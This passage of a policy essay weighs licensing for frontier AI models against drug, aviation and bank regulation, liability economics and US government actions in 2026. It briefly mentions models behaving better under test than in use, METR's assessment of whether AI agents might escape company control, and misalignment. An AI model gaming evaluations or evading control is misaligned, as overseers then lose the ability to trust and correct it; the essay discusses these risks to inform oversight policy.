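This would give the authority the advantage that EASA has with aircraft, because it would agree on the tests before seeing the results. But EASA starts from standing specifications that engineers have built up over decades, whereas Salvador's authority would have to write most of its list while the model was training. Salvador names the list of requirements and the reliability of the experiments among five main obstacles, along with unauthorised use inside companies, a computing threshold that may catch safe models, and the burden on innovation. His most urgent recommendations are better tests, agreement on when a model is ready for release, and ways to track large-scale computing, all of which have to come before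 any licence.

Salvador supports the comparison with aviation by noting that American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that the FAA had certified.

In 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, put as much weight on the information that the FDA forces companies to produce as on its power to refuse approval. It also stressed that drug companies must show that a product works, a requirement missing from most proposals for frontier models. A benefit test would be difficult to apply to a model with thousands of uses, but without one an authority cannot judge what risk is worth accepting.

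Two designs under discussion in 2026 are meant to solve the shortage of public experts. The first would copy FINRA, the private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and inspects them under the supervision of a federal agency. Brokers must join and fund it. An AI version could pay industry salaries and change its rules quickly. But FINRA has about 3,000 member firms. A body for frontier developers might have fewer than ten, so each would have far more influence over it. EU limits on delegating discretion would also restrict what such a body could decide.

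The other design would place public examiners permanently inside the companies, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. An examiner who sits with the engineers could learn about a risky experiment before it began. But inspectors who work alongside the same people for years can become sympathetic to them, which is one reason the US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years.

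### What approval needs in order to work

All these designs assume that an authority could tell a safe model from a dangerous one and find out what companies were doing. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined those assumptions by asking why approval works for medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied the FDA for decades and developed the model of regulatory errors with Ting.

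The two researchers define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Because the regulator can refuse approval, it has power over how companies test, and the results give it grounds for refusing. Companies also test more because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. A drug company has a further reason to behave well, since much of its profit will come from future products that the same agency must approve. This incentive could be even stronger for AI developers, because they replace their best models within months.

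Several other conditions hold for medicines. The product and the company responsible for it are easy to identify. Assessors know most of the ways the product could cause harm and can measure how often it does so. A company can hardly run a clinical trial or sell a new drug in secret, because hospitals, insurers and doctors are involved. Carpenter and Ezell looked for the same conditions in frontier AI and found that several of them fit poorly.

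### A product that keeps changing

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients. A model is less uniform, because a company can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would struggle to decide when a model had become a new product, and whether an incident with one version revealed anything about another.

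Responsibility for a model is also spread out. The company that offers it to the public may not have trained it, and may lack the expertise or access to test it properly. Doctors and pharmacists usually control how patients use powerful drugs, but no comparable profession controls how people use models.

Frequent updates make these problems worse. If a model is out of date after six months, a 30-day review takes a sixth of its useful life, and a review as long as EMA's would take longer than that life. Aviation partly solves this by letting approved aircraft companies make minor changes without asking EASA. An AI authority could likewise permit a range of updates in advance and require a new review if tests showed a clear increase in, say, hacking ability. The authority would then depend on the developer to describe its changes honestly, which is where the certification of the 737 MAX went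 wrong.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Assessors who review a new medicine know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure it. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI. Experts may be able to list the possible disasters but not say how likely they are, or they may be unable to list them all.

Developers search for dangers through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests. Both tend to cover only the scenarios testers have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in American house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

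The statistics of drug trials don't transfer easily to AI models either. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000 similar patients. Passing 3,000 tests supports the same confidence in a model only for requests that resemble the tests, and an attacker will look for one that doesn't. Even a model that fails dangerously only once in a million requests would do so 1,000 times a day if it handled a billion requests daily.

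### Failed experiments and risks that spread

A model that fails its safety tests still works and could be stolen, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin earlier, with a large training run, certain changes to a trained model or the operation of a large data centre. An authority would then have to decide before the evidence it most needs existed. It could examine the developer's security, but could only estimate what the model would be able to do.

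Harm from AI can also spread well beyond the people who use it. Someone in one country can use a model to attack computers in another, and developers may move to wherever the rules are weakest. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common minimum rules across countries matter far more for AI than for medicines. But they are wary of complete uniformity, because regulators learn from one another's different approaches. They also note that countries do not always converge on the weaker rules. Europe used to regulate medicines more loosely than the United States, but moved towards the stricter American system.

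Even a strong regulator finds it hard to make companies finish their tests once a product is on sale, because it has lost much of its leverage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. This is an argument for demanding the important evidence before release, provided that somebody knows how to produce it.

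### When approval could work for AI

Carpenter and Ezell consider approval possible for frontier AI. It would be more practical if a few large companies built the most capable models, if training used so much computing power that outsiders could detect it, if experts had proper access to the models, and if researchers found reliable indicators of catastrophic risk.

The first two conditions largely hold today. The leading developers are well known, and their data centres are hard to hide. This could change if training becomes cheaper, or if new methods make existing models much more capable without a large training run. Carpenter and Ezell see the greatest obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing the rules on testing and development, and the lack of established indicators for the worst risks.

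One proposal is to learn from lighter rules first, such as registration, reporting and incident databases. The FDA's powers grew in a similar way. Under a 1906 law, the US government could act against harmful medicines only after they were on sale. Review before sale began in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. From 1962, companies also had to prove that their drugs worked.

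The history also shows the danger of this approach, because each major step followed a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to recover from. People who expect AI accidents to start small can reasonably prefer to build up regulation gradually. Those who think the first serious accident might be irreversible have good reason to want a licence before the tests are ready, even though it would stop some harmless models.

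### Approval, testing and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models a situation in which nobody knows in advance how much harm an algorithm will do to people other than its developer and users. In this model, requiring approval does not lead to the best outcome for society, and neither does compulsory testing on its own. If testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability for harm comes close to that outcome, even when developers cannot pay for all the damage they might do.

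Requiring approval may not lead developers to build the model that is best for society. In an invented example, a developer can build either a cautious model that earns €10 million and harms nobody, or an ambitious one that earns €14 million but has a 1% chance of causing €1.2 billion of harm. The ambitious model's expected harm is €12 million, which leaves a net benefit of €2 million, so an authority that approves any model with a positive net benefit will approve it. The developer will choose the ambitious model because it earns more, although society would be €8 million better off with the cautious one.

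Full liability would reverse that choice, because the developer would expect to keep only €2 million from the ambitious model. But if the company has only €100 million to lose, its expected payment falls to €1 million and the ambitious model is attractive again. A cheap test that catches nine in ten of the dangerous cases before release would cut the expected harm to €1.2 million, making the ambitious model the better choice for society as well. The test would prevent most of the disasters too large for the company to pay for, and liability would give it a reason to avoid harms within its means.

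*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) went further and proposed liability as the main way to regulate AI, with careful rules for dividing it between developers and the companies that deploy their models. The EU is moving partly in this direction with a new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects that injure people or damage their property.

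Liability works poorly when victims cannot trace the harm or the company cannot pay for it. The economists' result is a good argument against relying on a licence alone, but it also assumes a cheap test that reveals the harm, and reliable tests are scarce.

### What an outside examiner can conclude today

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to doing an examiner's job. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape the companies' control, in a pilot study published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research, and updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

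METR stated in the pilot report that, except where it noted otherwise, the published version omitted no company information important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because readers cannot otherwise tell whether an examiner relied on evidence they cannot see. But the assessment covered only the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, and METR has no power to stop a company from using a model.

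A licensing authority would have that power, but it would need to know how to act on an uncertain assessment. For example, an examiner might judge that a new model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but mainly because it was not yet capable enough, a reason that would no longer hold as models improved. The examiner might also be unable to rule out misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

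The result would then depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer had to show that its model was not misaligned, the authority would have to refuse the model, and probably every comparable one too. If the authority had to show that the model was dangerous, it would probably have to approve it. As a middle option, the authority could grant a short licence that depended on specific safeguards and ended when the model's successor reached a defined level of ability. This would resemble conditional authorisation for medicines, and the authority would likewise need to act if better evidence never arrived.

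### Incumbents, experts and open models

Critics suspect that a licence requirement would benefit large developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and Salvador lists other company heads as supporters of approval. If an application cost €10 million, it would add 1% to a €1 billion training budget but 10% to a €100 million one. A high computing threshold would exempt most small companies, and an authority could charge them lower fees. Neither measure would fully protect a newcomer that grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

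This is in tension with Carpenter and Ezell's conditions. An authority can watch five companies more easily than 50, so approval works best in a concentrated market, but requiring approval may itself make the market more concentrated.

The shortage of experts is more urgent. Carpenter and Ezell use American labour statistics to put the number of government bank examiners in 2022 at over 60,000. The true number is probably lower, because those statistics also cover private employers, but AI oversight has no workforce of that size. An authority for frontier models would need far fewer people, since it would examine only a handful of companies, but it would have to recruit them from a small group of specialists whom those companies also want to hire. Resident examiners or a body funded by the industry might help, but either would make oversight somewhat less independent.

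Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a licence can achieve. If the authority refused a licence for a closed model and an open model matched it within a few months, anyone could download a model with similar abilities before the developer's appeal was over. The authority could require companies that host the open model in the EU to hold a licence, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

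A delay of a few months could still be useful. If a model is unusually good at finding security flaws, software companies could use the time to fix them. Open models may also lag further behind in a particular dangerous skill than they do in general. The objection is much stronger against a licence that takes a year than against one that takes a month. The objection also makes agreement with other governments, including China's, more valuable.

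### The American experience in 2026

The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, but in June 2026 its government began to influence who could use them and when. The table separates what companies had to do from what they agreed to do.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| **2 June** | An executive order seeks early access to advanced models | Voluntary for companies |
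| **12 June** | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Binding |
| **Late June** | The White House asks OpenAI to restrict its next model | A request |
| **30 June** | The Commerce Department withdraws its order to Anthropic | Ends the binding controls |
| **29 September** | Six companies sign an accord on safety controls and audits | Voluntary |
| **3 December** | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord | Voluntary |

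The executive order came from an administration that had promised less regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of the previous government's AI policies among the administration's achievements. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) saw some continuity with the voluntary testing commitments of 2023, and advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access when planning a release. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

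Ten days later the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of American export-control powers for such a purpose.

The US government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases. It still supported letting the government block unsafe releases through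 a clear, fair and transparent process set out in law. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group of security researchers, also accepted that states may regulate AI companies but called for a more transparent process.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had intelligence it could not publish. An emergency power that works within hours is also valuable if a model is dangerous. But because the government published neither a standard nor its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped a serious threat or made an expensive mistake.

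Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and then lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that the models no longer needed an export licence. He cited an evaluation of the risks they "now" presented.

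The White House asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Customers needed government clearance to use the model (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). About 20 organisations received access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI said it did not want this to become normal.

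When the government dropped the restrictions in early July, a White House official denied having given OpenAI approval, saying none was necessary (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). That was legally correct, but refusing the request would have been risky, because OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best models off the market. At the end of July it was still unclear how reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary (Hess' *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026)).

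The September accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, again relied on the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

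The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the published commitments do not make a model's release depend on the auditors' findings.

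By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, neither American approach is approval regulation. In June the government used a veto without first requiring a defined test. Under the accord, companies will pay for audits that carry no veto. The audits could still help develop the tests a licensing authority would need, if the auditors get enough access and publish their methods. The deadlines the companies accepted do not commit them to either.
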